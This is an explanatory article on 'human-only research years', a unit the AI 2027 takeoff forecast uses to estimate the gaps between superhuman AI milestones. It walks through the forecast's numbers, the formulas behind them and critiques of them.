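# Human-only research years as a measure of the gaps between superhuman AI milestones

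## What a human-only research year is and where the unit came from

A human-only research year is a unit for measuring the gap between two levels of AI ability. It is the software progress that a fixed staff of human AI researchers would make in one year, with fixed computing power and no AI help in the research. Forecasters use it to estimate how fast AI might improve once AI systems do much of the research. If unaided humans would need 19 years to get from one level of ability to the next, and AI systems do the same research at an average of about 64 times the human pace, the AI systems would reach the next level in 19 ÷ 64 years, which is about 0.3 years, or three and a half months.

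The 19 years come from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of this kind. It describes a scenario in which AI goes from an unreliable office assistant to better than every human at every mental task by the end of 2027. It came out on 3 April 2025 with several technical supplements. One of these, Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), covers the last part of the scenario, the "takeoff" from AI that can code as well as the best human engineers to AI that far exceeds people at everything. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong competitive record.

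Their forecast assumes that a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027, the date in the scenario, and estimates how long the remaining milestones would take. The team considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level general AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Because the forecast is conditional, a reader can reject the starting date and still find the takeoff estimates worth debating.

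### Software and hardware

Companies train AI models by running an enormous computation over data until the model performs well. People in the field call the computing power "compute" and count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. To build a better model, a company can use more compute or get more out of the compute it already has. Kokotajlo and Lifland use "hardware" for the amount of compute and "software" for the algorithms and data that turn compute into capable AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) counts a slightly broader range of advances as software, from more efficient training to better synthetic data and even improved management of research teams.

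One common way to put a number on software progress, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* follows, is to ask how much less training compute a company needs to reach the same level of capability. If better algorithms halve the requirement, the company's existing chips do the work of twice as many. That gives a single quantity for both kinds of progress. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, the definition in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). A company with three times the compute and four times the software efficiency has twelve times the effective compute. (The phrase has a rival meaning. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it for the amount of research labour that a company's chips can supply when they run AI researchers, counted in researcher-equivalents.)

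Software can also improve in ways that compute savings measure poorly. Kokotajlo and Lifland distinguish getting the same performance with less compute from getting better performance with the same compute. They suspect that better algorithms can reach abilities that older algorithms could not reach with any amount of compute. Human-only research years measure this second kind of improvement, in which researchers have to get a more capable AI out of the same chips.

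Hardware is left out because feedback is much quicker in software. A lab can put a better algorithm into its next training run almost at once, while a better chip design has to wait for factories. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says the usual cycle of manufacturing and construction takes years. If AI research speeds itself up within months, it will do so through software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* found it plausible that improvements in software could make AI progress faster and faster with hardware held constant.

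A human-only research year counts only progress from software work. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* estimated that better algorithms made up only about half of AI progress in the mid-2020s, and growing compute supplied the rest. By that estimate, a calendar year then brought roughly twice as much progress as a year of software work alone. Nineteen human-only research years is still a lot of progress, but less than 19 more calendar years at that pace would bring.

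### The four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into two activities, selecting experiments and implementing them. Selection includes having ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results, and skill at it is called *research taste*. Implementation means writing the code, running it and watching for problems. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master implementation first, because a computer can check whether code works much more easily than whether a research idea was good.

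A **superhuman coder (SC)** does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but much faster and in many copies. Under the full definition, an AI company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would on average finish coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the company's top coder needs. A company with 200 researchers could run 6,000 such agents. Humans would still decide what the agents should work on.

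A **superhuman AI researcher (SAR)** does the best human researcher's entire job, including research taste, with the same thirtyfold speed and thirtyfold numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that an SC will already be an SAR when it arrives, which could happen if coding is the last skill AI learns.

A **superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR)** is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and median researchers at an AI company. Gaps are measured as ratios, so twice the gap means the ratio squared. If the best researcher's work were worth three times the median researcher's, a SIAR's would be worth nine times the best researcher's, before counting its speed and number of copies.

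The definition of **artificial superintelligence (ASI)** applies the same doubling to every cognitive task and uses whole professions for the human comparison instead of one company's staff. In each field, the gap between an ASI and the best professional is twice the gap between the best professional and the median one.

These definitions have since changed. The AI Futures Project's later model no longer requires the SAR to have thirtyfold speed and numbers, only to match a staff of top researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could have the best human team in the world. That is easier to reach than the SAR of April 2025, so a date for one doesn't apply to the other.

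### The thought experiment

The human-only gap between a superhuman coder (SC) and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is the number of years a company that has just built an SC would need to build an SAR without using the SC to speed up the research. The company keeps the same number of human researchers and the same chips, and it may not train any system with more total FLOP than it spent on the SC. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the gaps from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and from SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in the same way.

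Researchers in a human-only year still need AI models to study, so they may run experiments on models, use them to generate training data, and train one model on another's outputs. They may not let an AI choose experiments, carry them out or improve the training process. A lab may enlarge its training runs by about 1% if it does so to test an algorithm.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also set the size of the human staff by projecting the leading company's past hiring trends forward, as if no automation had happened. Using the company's actual staff could distort the measure. If a company dismissed most of its researchers because AI had made them redundant, the humans-only version of that company would progress much more slowly, and AI would seem to be giving a far larger speedup even though the AI itself hadn't changed. Kokotajlo and Lifland present their method as the least bad one they could find.

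A human-only research year measures time and effort, and the amount of improvement it represents isn't constant. AI research gets harder as it goes because a field can find each idea only once. Tadepalli gives examples of easy gains that AI labs have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. A year of human work after the SIAR milestone would probably improve efficiency less than a year after the SC, so the same improvement would count as more human-only years after the SIAR.

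It also explains why the division at the start is legitimate. The divisor is the *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. In the scenario's early 2026, for instance, a company with a multiplier of 1.5 makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The comparison is always with humans working on the same problems at the same stage. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that the gap can be divided by the multiplier because both refer to the same stage of diminishing returns. A multiplier of 250 therefore means that AI improves 250 times faster than it would with only human researchers at that future point, when the easy ideas may well be gone, rather than 250 times faster than it does today. The blog Second Thoughts makes this distinction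 in a footnote to *When Decades Become Days*, its analysis of the scenario.

In the same interview, Lifland said the method's biggest weakness is that it's hard to know how to ask anyone about human-only years. No lab has ever tested how long the research would take humans working without AI, and none is going to.

### The forecast in numbers

Here are Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates, all conditional on an SC in March 2027 and no growth in training compute. The ranges are 80% intervals unless marked otherwise in the table.

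| Milestone | Median date | Progress multiplier | Human-only gap to the next milestone | Calendar gap to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 0.3 years (15% chance of 0; 90th percentile 0.95) |
| SAR | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years (0.04 to 56) |
| SIAR | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years (0.01 to over 100) |
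| ASI | April 2028 | 2,000 | – | – |

The human-only gaps add up to 118 years. Because the multiplier rises as the work goes on, each gap is divided by an average multiplier. The 64 in the opening example is the average for a multiplier that rises exponentially from 25 at the SAR to 250 at the SIAR. Each human-only gap is about five times as long as the one before it, but the multipliers grow at least that fast, so a 95-year gap can take less calendar time than a 4-year one.

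The three calendar medians add up to about nine months, but the median date for ASI is thirteen months after the SC. The two figures differ because each estimate has a long tail on the slow side, and the medians of lopsided distributions don't add up to the median of the total. For the step from SIAR to ASI, the human-only estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million, though the authors think the top of that range is probably too high. The calendar ranges also don't show all of the uncertainty, because the authors did not have time to model their uncertainty about the multipliers. In December 2025 they added a note to the forecast that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

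People now often describe AI's potential effects as a century of progress compressed into a much shorter time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, argues that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. That claim concerns technology in general and research effort across the whole world, whereas the 118 years above concern only one company's AI software.

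Estimating how long an imaginary company of humans would take, instead of guessing calendar dates directly, separates how hard a step is from how fast the workers are. People can then disagree about one without disagreeing about the other. For their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch about the step from SAR to SIAR, assuming an SAR in 2027. The three who answered gave a combined median of 11.5 human-only years, against Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, so they thought the step was easier. But they expected it to take about a year on the calendar, against Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. Dividing the human-only years by the calendar years suggests an average speedup of 11 or 12 for the FutureSearch forecasters and about 64 for Kokotajlo and Lifland, though three people are a small sample and a ratio of medians is a crude measure. Anyone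 who compared only the calendar estimates would have wrongly concluded that the FutureSearch forecasters thought the step was harder, when they actually expected the workers to be slower.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the 2025 forecast with a model in which compute also grows, and renamed the progress multiplier "AI software R&D uplift". On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expect an SAR, by the newer and easier definition, in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

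To forecast in human-only research years, a forecaster first settles the rules of the baseline, then estimates the human-only gaps, starting with the one from SC to SAR. The forecaster next estimates how much AI at each milestone speeds up the research, and uses those estimates to convert the gaps into calendar time. Finally, the forecaster checks the result against the speedups AI companies are already seeing and against methods that don't use a human-only baseline.

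## Estimating the first gap by judgement

When Kokotajlo and Lifland made their forecast in April 2025, neither a superhuman coder (SC) nor a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) existed, so they had no trend to extend from one to the other. They listed what the first SC might lack, gave each possibility a probability, and guessed how long human researchers without AI help would take to supply what was missing.

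| What the first SC lacks | Chance | Median human-only years | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 | – |
| Skills that new training can teach without more compute | 25% | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Skills that take much more compute to teach | 30% | about 5 | 2 to 15 |
| Something that requires new science | 30% | about 5 | 2 to 15 |

### What a superhuman coder might lack

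The 15% probability of a zero gap mostly reflects ignorance. Tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa (Moravec's paradox). Forecasters have been poor at guessing which skills AI will pick up last, so research taste might not lag behind coding at all. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest two ways this could happen. Training an AI to code as well as the best engineers might make it good at research too, because skills often carry over between related tasks. Or great engineers and great scientists might share general habits, such as making plans and noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know.

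Tests from the second half of 2026 give mixed evidence on this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design experiments and draw conclusions from the results. It scored each model by how much experimental compute the model needed to match the best human expert on the task. By that measure, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. However, the researchers chose the problems in advance, so the test did not measure how well models choose problems themselves.

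Models are still worse than people at judging what is worth trying. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with human researchers' 2026 papers in that area. The proposals matched the human papers on problems and motivations far more often than on concrete approaches. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models judge 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Both tests use human choices as the standard, so an AI with better taste than the field could score worse because of it. Still, the results suggest that AI remains worse than human researchers at choosing research directions even as its experimental skill improves quickly, which is some evidence against a gap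 of zero.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think the most likely problem, at 55%, is that the SC has never practised the right things. AI companies teach skills in *training environments*, which set tasks for a model and score its attempts. An environment for researchers might put the model in charge of a team of SCs and ask it to replicate a paper or predict an experiment's result before it runs. It might also ask a model whose knowledge stops six months ago to predict the best breakthroughs since then.

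Such work is hard to score because the right answer may be unknown. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that coding is hard to score too, since no automatic test can check whether code is clean and does what the lead scientist had in mind. The company in their forecast has still managed to train an SC by this point, so they argue that whatever worked for coding may work for research with some extra tinkering.

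The time this takes depends on how much compute the new environments need. If they need no more than the old ones, engineers only have to design, build and test them, which Kokotajlo and Lifland guess would take 1 to 4 years. But research projects are bigger than coding projects, so the model might have to practise running large teams of agents through projects that last years from the agents' point of view, whereas an SC could learn from projects that last months. The company gets no extra chips in a human-only year, so it would have to wait until better algorithms let it do this training with the chips it has. This raises the estimate to about 5 years.

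The last 30% covers the possibility that more practice can't close the gap. Research may require learning from very little data, and an AI's ability to do that may depend on its basic design and learning algorithm, regardless of its training environments. Or the value of research may be so much harder to judge than code, which a computer can test, that closing the gap requires inventing new methods.

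Kokotajlo and Lifland think such a barrier would take years to overcome, "but not decades". Their example is the progress from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, which they say took about a decade. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned from an enormous number of games, while EfficientZero learned Atari video games from about two hours of play each. The interval was closer to five years, since AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and EfficientZero came out in 2021. The example shows that researchers can fix a serious weakness in a few years. It is weaker evidence of how long such weaknesses usually last, because anyone who looks for examples among solved problems will miss the unsolved ones.

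Their stronger argument is that an obstacle big enough to delay the SAR for decades would probably have delayed the SC too, and the forecast assumes that the SC already exists.

### From four cases to one number

Estimates of duration are uncertain by a factor. A 5-year job, for example, might well take 2 years or 12, about 2.5 times shorter or longer. The natural average is therefore a geometric mean, which multiplies values instead of adding them. The three non-zero cases have a combined probability of 85%, with 25% on the 2-year case and 60% on the two 5-year cases, so the weighted average is 2^(25/85) × 5^(60/85), or about 3.8 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland round this to 4 and give an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years.

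The 4-year estimate applies only if the first SC is not already an SAR. Including the 15% chance that it is, which would make the gap zero, lowers the overall median to about 3.4 years. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay that questions the forecast's speed, gives the same figure.

The median depends little on which case is right. Someone sure that the gap required new science would estimate 5 years, and someone sure that it required only new environments would estimate 2. To get a median of 15 or 30 years, a critic has to dispute the lengths of the cases, but not their probabilities.

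The forecast gives two different 90th percentiles for a non-zero gap. Its main tables give 10 years, but its discussion of the next gap, from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher, gives 20. The chance of a gap longer than 20 years is only 1 or 2% under the first figure, compared with 10% under the second. The smaller figure fits the casework better, since combining the three cases directly gives about 12 years. It also fits the calendar forecast for this step, which has a 90th percentile of 0.95 years at an average speedup of about ten. The larger figure still matters because Kokotajlo and Lifland cite it when they set the wide range they use to estimate the later gaps.

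### How to ask for such a number

The estimates of human-only years are two people's guesses. Lifland said in the 2026 AXRP interview that Kokotajlo had some ideas about the numbers, which Lifland then roughly extrapolated to more of the milestones. For the speedups, they could draw on surveys. AI researchers can reasonably estimate how much slower their work would go with a tenth of the compute, because they have experience of waiting for chips, but nobody has experience of having a superhuman coder and not being allowed to use it. This is why Lifland thought the method's biggest weakness was the difficulty of knowing how to ask about human-only years.

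Anyone asking directly for a human-only estimate would have to explain an AI that doesn't exist, a fixed staff, fixed chips, a cap on training and a ban on using AI for the research. Many people would probably answer an easier question instead, such as when they expect an SAR to arrive. Four forecasters from FutureSearch estimated the calendar time from SC to SAR, and their combined median was 0.55 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. The forecast reports no human-only estimate from them for this gap, so we can't tell whether they expected the research to be harder or AI to speed it up less.

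It might help to start from a past advance that researchers remember. An interviewer could ask how long it would have taken if the lab had got no new chips after the start, and then how much bigger or smaller the step from SC to SAR seems. Another way is to ask what fraction of the distance a field has already covered, a method whose past results are on record.

### Hanson's question

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent years in AI research, began putting this question to AI experts in 2012. He asked people with about 20 years in a subfield what fraction of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. They were to judge the subfield as people had understood it 20 years earlier, so that nobody could redefine it around its successes.

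Hanson's own answer was 5 to 10%, and many of the experts gave similar answers. The answer was under 1% for robotic grasping and 20% for natural language processing, while in constraint satisfaction the experts said AI had passed human level 20 years earlier. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe many centuries.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* turned the answers into dates. If a field has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 400 years at that pace. Hanson's sample implied a median of 372 more years, counting from 2020. But a 2016 survey asked a much larger group of machine learning researchers almost the same question, and their answers implied only 36. The figure was 142 among the eight with at least 20 years in their subfield, and 24 among those with less than ten. The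 most experienced researchers may have been averaging slow early decades with a fast recent one, since 67% of all respondents said progress was speeding up.

Answers to the same kind of question therefore ranged from 24 to 372 years, depending on who was asked. The question also implicitly assumed that compute would keep growing. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the 20 years before Hanson's survey. Continuing "at current rates" for 372 years would multiply it by an absurd factor of about 10^56. Hanson's years can't be substituted for human-only years, which include no compute growth.

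The fraction of progress made so far is also a poor guide to the time left if progress is fastest near the end. In 2013 Claire Cardie, an expert in natural language processing, told Hanson that the field had come 20% of the way in 20 years. At a constant pace, the rest would have taken another 80 years. Within about ten years, language models were matching people on many of the field's standard tests.

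At the time, experts who estimated a date directly were saying 30 or 40 years. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, offered several explanations for the mismatch with Hanson's results. One was that people predicting when a project will finish tend to imagine the steps and underestimate the time, whereas people asked about past progress look at the record. The 2016 survey is some evidence against this, because in one version of the question, respondents' direct estimates had the same median as the estimates AI Impacts calculated from their fractions. The choice of experts may have mattered more than the wording.

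### Too short or too long

Grace's explanation gives reason to distrust Kokotajlo and Lifland's casework, because they made their estimate by imagining the steps. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* makes this objection by citing Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. One of the forecast's authors replied that the criticism was reasonable to the extent that their method resembled planning. But recent AI forecasts have often overestimated how long progress would take. One AI 2027 author recalled that their median for human-level general AI had moved from about 2060 to 2031 in three years.

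People also disagree about how much an SAR has to be able to do. The essay's follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, explains that its author had first imagined an AI that does what people with the job title "AI researcher" do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that an SAR has to beat human researchers at every task that could hold up the work. Greenblatt thought it would probably need to rival the best experts at basically everything except vision. This made the essay's author less worried about bottlenecks, but the author argued that if an SAR is that broad, a range of 1.5 to 10 years for the gap is unreasonably low.

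Lifland answered that an SC has to be broad too. Coding projects that last months are often as vague as research and offer few chances to check that the work is on track. An AI that can handle them may already have most of what research requires. I find this a reasonable argument for a short gap, but requiring that breadth also makes the SC harder to build. A forecaster who combines an early SC date based on an easy definition with a short gap based on a demanding one will predict a takeoff that starts too soon.

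Greenblatt, who thinks a fast software-driven takeoff is likely, restated the forecast's gap as about 5 years. Greenblatt's own range for unaided humans with fixed compute was 3 to 10 years, not something like 30. AI took about ten years to go from AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, to GPT-4, and the step from SC to SAR seems much smaller. Greenblatt acknowledged that growing compute drove much of that progress. Researchers can also test whether an AI's idea improved a model, at least on a small scale, and use the result as a training signal.

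In the discussion under the essay, Greenblatt said that the forecast's human-only gaps were "somewhat too long" and its speedups too high, and on balance expected a somewhat slower takeoff. The remark covers all the gaps, but Greenblatt may have been thinking mainly of the later ones, since 3 to 10 years is no shorter than the forecast's range for the first.

### Checking an estimate of this kind

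The 4-year estimate uses the April 2025 definition of SAR, not the easier one that replaced it.

Any historical comparison needs an adjustment for compute. If software supplied only about half of AI progress, as the AI 2027 team estimated for the mid-2020s, the six calendar years from AlphaGo to EfficientZero equal about 12 human-only years. This rough estimate is within the 2-to-15-year range for new science but well above its median of 5. A leading lab in 2027 would have far more researchers than the teams of 2016, which would lower the estimate.

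A reader should also look for cases missing from the list. Suppose that 10 of the 30 percentage points assigned to new science are for a barrier that would take humans about 50 years to overcome. This would hardly change the overall median, but it would more than double the 90th percentile. Anyone planning for a slow takeoff therefore can't ignore such a case, even though it matters little to someone who only wants to know the most likely outcome.

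The probabilities should change as evidence comes in. If AI becomes superhuman at coding while its judgement of research directions barely improves, the gap cannot be zero. If new training environments then improve that judgement quickly, the 2-year case becomes more likely. If several generations of environments fail to do so, the problem is probably scientific, and the estimate depends on the 5-year figure, which has the least evidence behind it.

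## Estimating later gaps by counting doublings of research effort

A forecaster can break the gap from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) into skills that the SC might lack. That doesn't work for the gap from an SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), because an SAR already does everything the best human researcher does. Nobody has worked with a researcher as far above the best humans as an SIAR would be, or knows what such a researcher would do differently.

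Kokotajlo and Lifland got around this by comparing the later steps with an earlier one. They estimated how much research people would need to take AI from the level of a company's median researcher to an SAR. They assumed a rule for how returns to research diminish and used it to calculate how much more research a bigger step would take. This gave medians of 19 human-only years from SAR to SIAR and 95 from SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

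### Counting in doublings

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of the research stock, which is all the research effort accumulated so far, multiplies AI's research ability by the same factor. A staff of fixed size adds one human-only year to the stock every year.

Suppose researchers have done 10 years of work so far, and each doubling of that total makes AI five times as good at research. The first fivefold improvement would then take another 10 years of work, the next 20, and the one after that 40. Each would take more work than the last because the easy ideas run out, but further improvement would always be possible.

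Forecasters usually express the rule with the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times research ability doubles for each doubling of the stock. If r is 2, doubling the stock makes AI four times as good at research. Research ability is proportional to the stock raised to the power r.

Tom Davidson used a similar rule in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It came from economists' models of growth, in which each further advance takes more research than the last. Researchers can test the rule on past data by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency, but they can't yet test it on AI that is better than every human researcher, which is the case Kokotajlo and Lifland apply it to.

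Counting in doublings suits the definition of a SIAR, whose lead over the best researcher is the square of the best researcher's lead over the median. The squared lead takes twice as many doublings as the original lead, however large the original lead is, so a forecaster can estimate the gap without knowing how much better the best researchers are than the median.

### The formula

S0 is the research stock when AI first matches the company's median researcher, and S1 is the stock when AI becomes an SAR. The step from S0 to S1 is the reference step, and Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the other steps against it.

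During the reference step the stock grows by a factor of S1/S0. It has to grow by that factor twice more to reach the SIAR, which brings it to S1 × (S1/S0)². Subtracting S1, the research already done by then, leaves the human-only gap:

SAR-to-SIAR gap = S1 × ((S1/S0)² − 1)

Kokotajlo and Lifland put S0 at about 10 years and the reference step at 5, so S1 is 15 and the stock grows by a factor of 1.5 in the reference step. Two more increases by the same factor take it from 15 to 22.5 and then to 33.75, so the gap is 18.75 years, or about 19. The step to a SIAR is twice the reference step in ability but takes almost four times as long.

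The full forecast simulated many possible lengths of the reference step, with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years, and produced the published interval of 2.3 to 380 years for the gap. The formula gives almost the same result without a simulation, since a reference step of 1 year implies a gap of 2.3 years and one of 25 years implies 394 years.

### Where the 5 and the 10 come from

Most of the 5 years is the 4-year gap from SC to SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a little because they guessed that AI would match the median researcher up to three months before the SC arrives. Their reason is that the typical SC has better research taste than only a quarter of the company's researchers, but codes so well that its work is worth more overall than a median researcher's.

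They convert those three months into as many as three human-only years, reasoning that an SC makes research go five times as fast. This looks like a mistake, since three months at five times the human pace is only 15 human-only months. It hardly matters for the median, because adding about a year to the 4-year gap still gives 5 years.

The top of the range matters much more. Kokotajlo and Lifland had two 90th percentiles for the gap from SC to SAR, 10 years and 20 years, and based the 25 years on the larger. Starting from 10 and adding two years for the earlier part would make the top of the reference step about 12 years, and the formula would then give a gap of 84 years instead of 394.

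They call the 10 years for S0 a quick estimate. It covers all the research before 2025 and the work from then until about the arrival of the SC, counted in years of research at the 2025 pace. The total is only 10 years, even though the field began in the 1950s, because so few people worked in it during the early decades. If research effort grows by 20% a year, all past years together amount to five years at the current pace.

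Here is the SAR-to-SIAR gap, in human-only years, if S0 is half or double their estimate:

| Reference step | S0 = 5 | S0 = 10 | S0 = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 years | 30 | 19 | 14 |
| 10 years | 120 | 60 | 38 |
| 25 years | 1,050 | 394 | 183 |

A smaller starting stock, S0, makes the gap longer because the same 5 years of work then represent more doublings. Going from 5 to 10 years is one doubling, while going from 20 to 25 is only about a third of a doubling. As the stock gets very large, the reference step uses up hardly any of the remaining ideas and the gap shrinks toward twice the length of that step, so no choice of S0 can bring the 19-year estimate below 10 years.

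S0 should perhaps be lower, because Kokotajlo and Lifland count the 10 years at the 2025 pace but the 5 years with the larger staff they project for 2027. If the company's research capacity doubled between those dates, the 10-year stock would equal only 5 years at the later pace, and the gap would be 30 years.

With S0 at 10, the FutureSearch forecasters' median of 11.5 years for this gap corresponds to a reference step of 3.6 years, and the top of their range, 27 years, corresponds to a step of 6.3 years. The two groups' medians are fairly close, but they differ much more on the slow cases, since Kokotajlo and Lifland's range goes up to 380 years.

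### From SIAR to ASI

Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the last step in jumps, where one jump is the distance in ability from SAR to SIAR. They thought an ASI was further away than a SIAR for two reasons.

An ASI has to outdo whole professions, where the median person is less skilled than the median researcher at a leading AI company. This widens the gap between the median and the best, and therefore the doubled gap that an ASI has to cross. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this would take a bit less than one more jump.

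They added only half a jump for reaching this level in every field besides AI research, because they expect many of an extremely good AI researcher's skills to carry over.

The total was 1.25 jumps, which they raised to 1.5, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5. They say they raised it because they expect r to increase. But a higher r would make each doubling of the stock bring a bigger improvement, shortening the step. Elsewhere in the forecast they expect r to fall, which is probably what they meant here too.

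The calculation has the same form as before. The stock grows by a factor of 2.25 between the SAR and the SIAR, reaching 33.75 years. A step of 1.5 jumps then multiplies it by 2.25^1.5, or about 3.4, to give 114 years. The gap is 114 minus 33.75, or about 80 years. If the step had stayed at 1.25 jumps, the gap would be 59 years.

The published median is 95 years because it comes from a simulation that varies both the reference step and the number of jumps. The median of the simulated results can differ from the result of combining the medians of those two quantities.

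The last gap is very sensitive to the length of the reference step. With the median inputs, the stock grows by a factor of 1.5 once on the way to the SAR, two more times by the SIAR and three more times by the ASI, so the final stock is 10 × 1.5^6. If the reference step took 10 years instead of 5, the factor would be 2 and the last gap would be 560 years instead of 80; if it took 4 years, the last gap would be 48 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 95 years therefore depends heavily on a number they could only guess to within a factor of five either way.

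### How the formula reaches a million years

The 80% interval for the gap from SIAR to ASI runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The upper bound comes from combining a fairly long reference step with a fairly large number of jumps, though no single input is anywhere near that large.

Suppose the reference step takes 15 years and an ASI is 5 jumps beyond a SIAR. Each value is at roughly the 80th percentile of its range, so neither is extreme. The stock grows by a factor of 2.5 in the reference step. Each jump involves twice as many doublings, so it multiplies the stock by 2.5², or 6.25. The first jump takes the stock from 25 years to about 156. Five more jumps multiply that by 6.25^5, or about 9,500, so the gap is about 1.5 million years.

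A long reference step means that research brings weak returns, and the formula applies those returns to every later step. A large number of jumps then requires many more doublings, each of which takes as long as all earlier research combined. In this example, people need about 13 doublings to get from SIAR to ASI, compared with fewer than two at the median.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think the top of this range is probably too high, but they note that software progress could conceivably slow dramatically before it reached an ASI if training compute never grew. That possibility is a reason to give the estimated gap a long tail, but it doesn't support any particular length. The million-year figure comes from combining two rough guesses, one of which is used in an exponent. It's also unclear what a million years of unaided research would mean.

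The formula also treats r as constant, although Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that r should fall over time, which would lengthen the gaps. They expected the effect to be small over short periods, but if r halved once AI reached the SAR, the step to the SIAR would need twice as many doublings, and the 19-year gap would become 61 years.

How fast r falls depends partly on how much room for improvement remains. GATE, an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, assumes by default that software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it is now. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this limit is far too low, and point out that Davidson's model uses a limit of a trillion times.

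### Working backwards to r

The formula for the gaps doesn't use r, but anyone who knows how much AI improves during the reference step can calculate r. Kokotajlo and Lifland did this to see whether their guesses were compatible with Davidson's research.

The estimate covers two cases. In both, AI's contribution to research speed rises about fivefold, or about 2.3 doublings, during the reference step. The fivefold figure comes from a small survey of researchers at AI companies.

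If the reference step takes 5 years, the stock grows from 10 to 15, which is about 0.6 of a doubling. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an r of about 4. If the step takes 10 years, the stock doubles once, so r is 2.3. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the 5-year case as their median and so adopted an r of about 4, which they called high compared with Davidson's calculations "but not wildly off".

This r comes from the same guess about the reference step as the 19 years, so it is not independent evidence for that figure. It is useful because it can be compared with other people's estimates of r from data.

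The team later gave values for r of 2.77 and 1.56 in different parts of the model, close to what the published medians imply. Between SAR and SIAR, the progress multiplier rises from 25 to 250 (3.3 doublings) while the stock grows from 15 to 34 years (1.2 doublings), so r is about 2.8. Between SIAR and ASI, the multiplier rises eightfold (3 doublings) while the stock grows from 34 to 129 years (1.9 doublings), so r is about 1.56.

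The drop from 4 to 2.8 comes mainly from a change in what they counted. For the reference step they used the whole difference between median and top researchers, including engineering. For the SIAR they counted only the difference in research taste, which was 3.25-fold in their survey, because they expected engineering to matter less by then. The further drop to 1.56 comes largely from reducing the ASI's multiplier to allow for falling returns. They did not similarly reduce r when they calculated the human-only years, apart from the small increase in the number of jumps.

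### Davidson's estimate

Davidson's best guess in 2022 was that r would be about 2 when AI fully automated AI research. By 2025 it was 1.2. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, explains how it gets there. It starts with a measurement from computer vision and makes five adjustments:

| Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Each time the number of researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times | 1.4 |
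| More efficient training also makes it possible to train more capable models | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to invent new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The adjustment for larger machines relies on two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI tracked only the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, and found a doubling time of 16 months. Forethought attributes the difference to easy discoveries that researchers make each time they get bigger computers. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips wouldn't have these discoveries to make, so Forethought multiplies r by 9/16.

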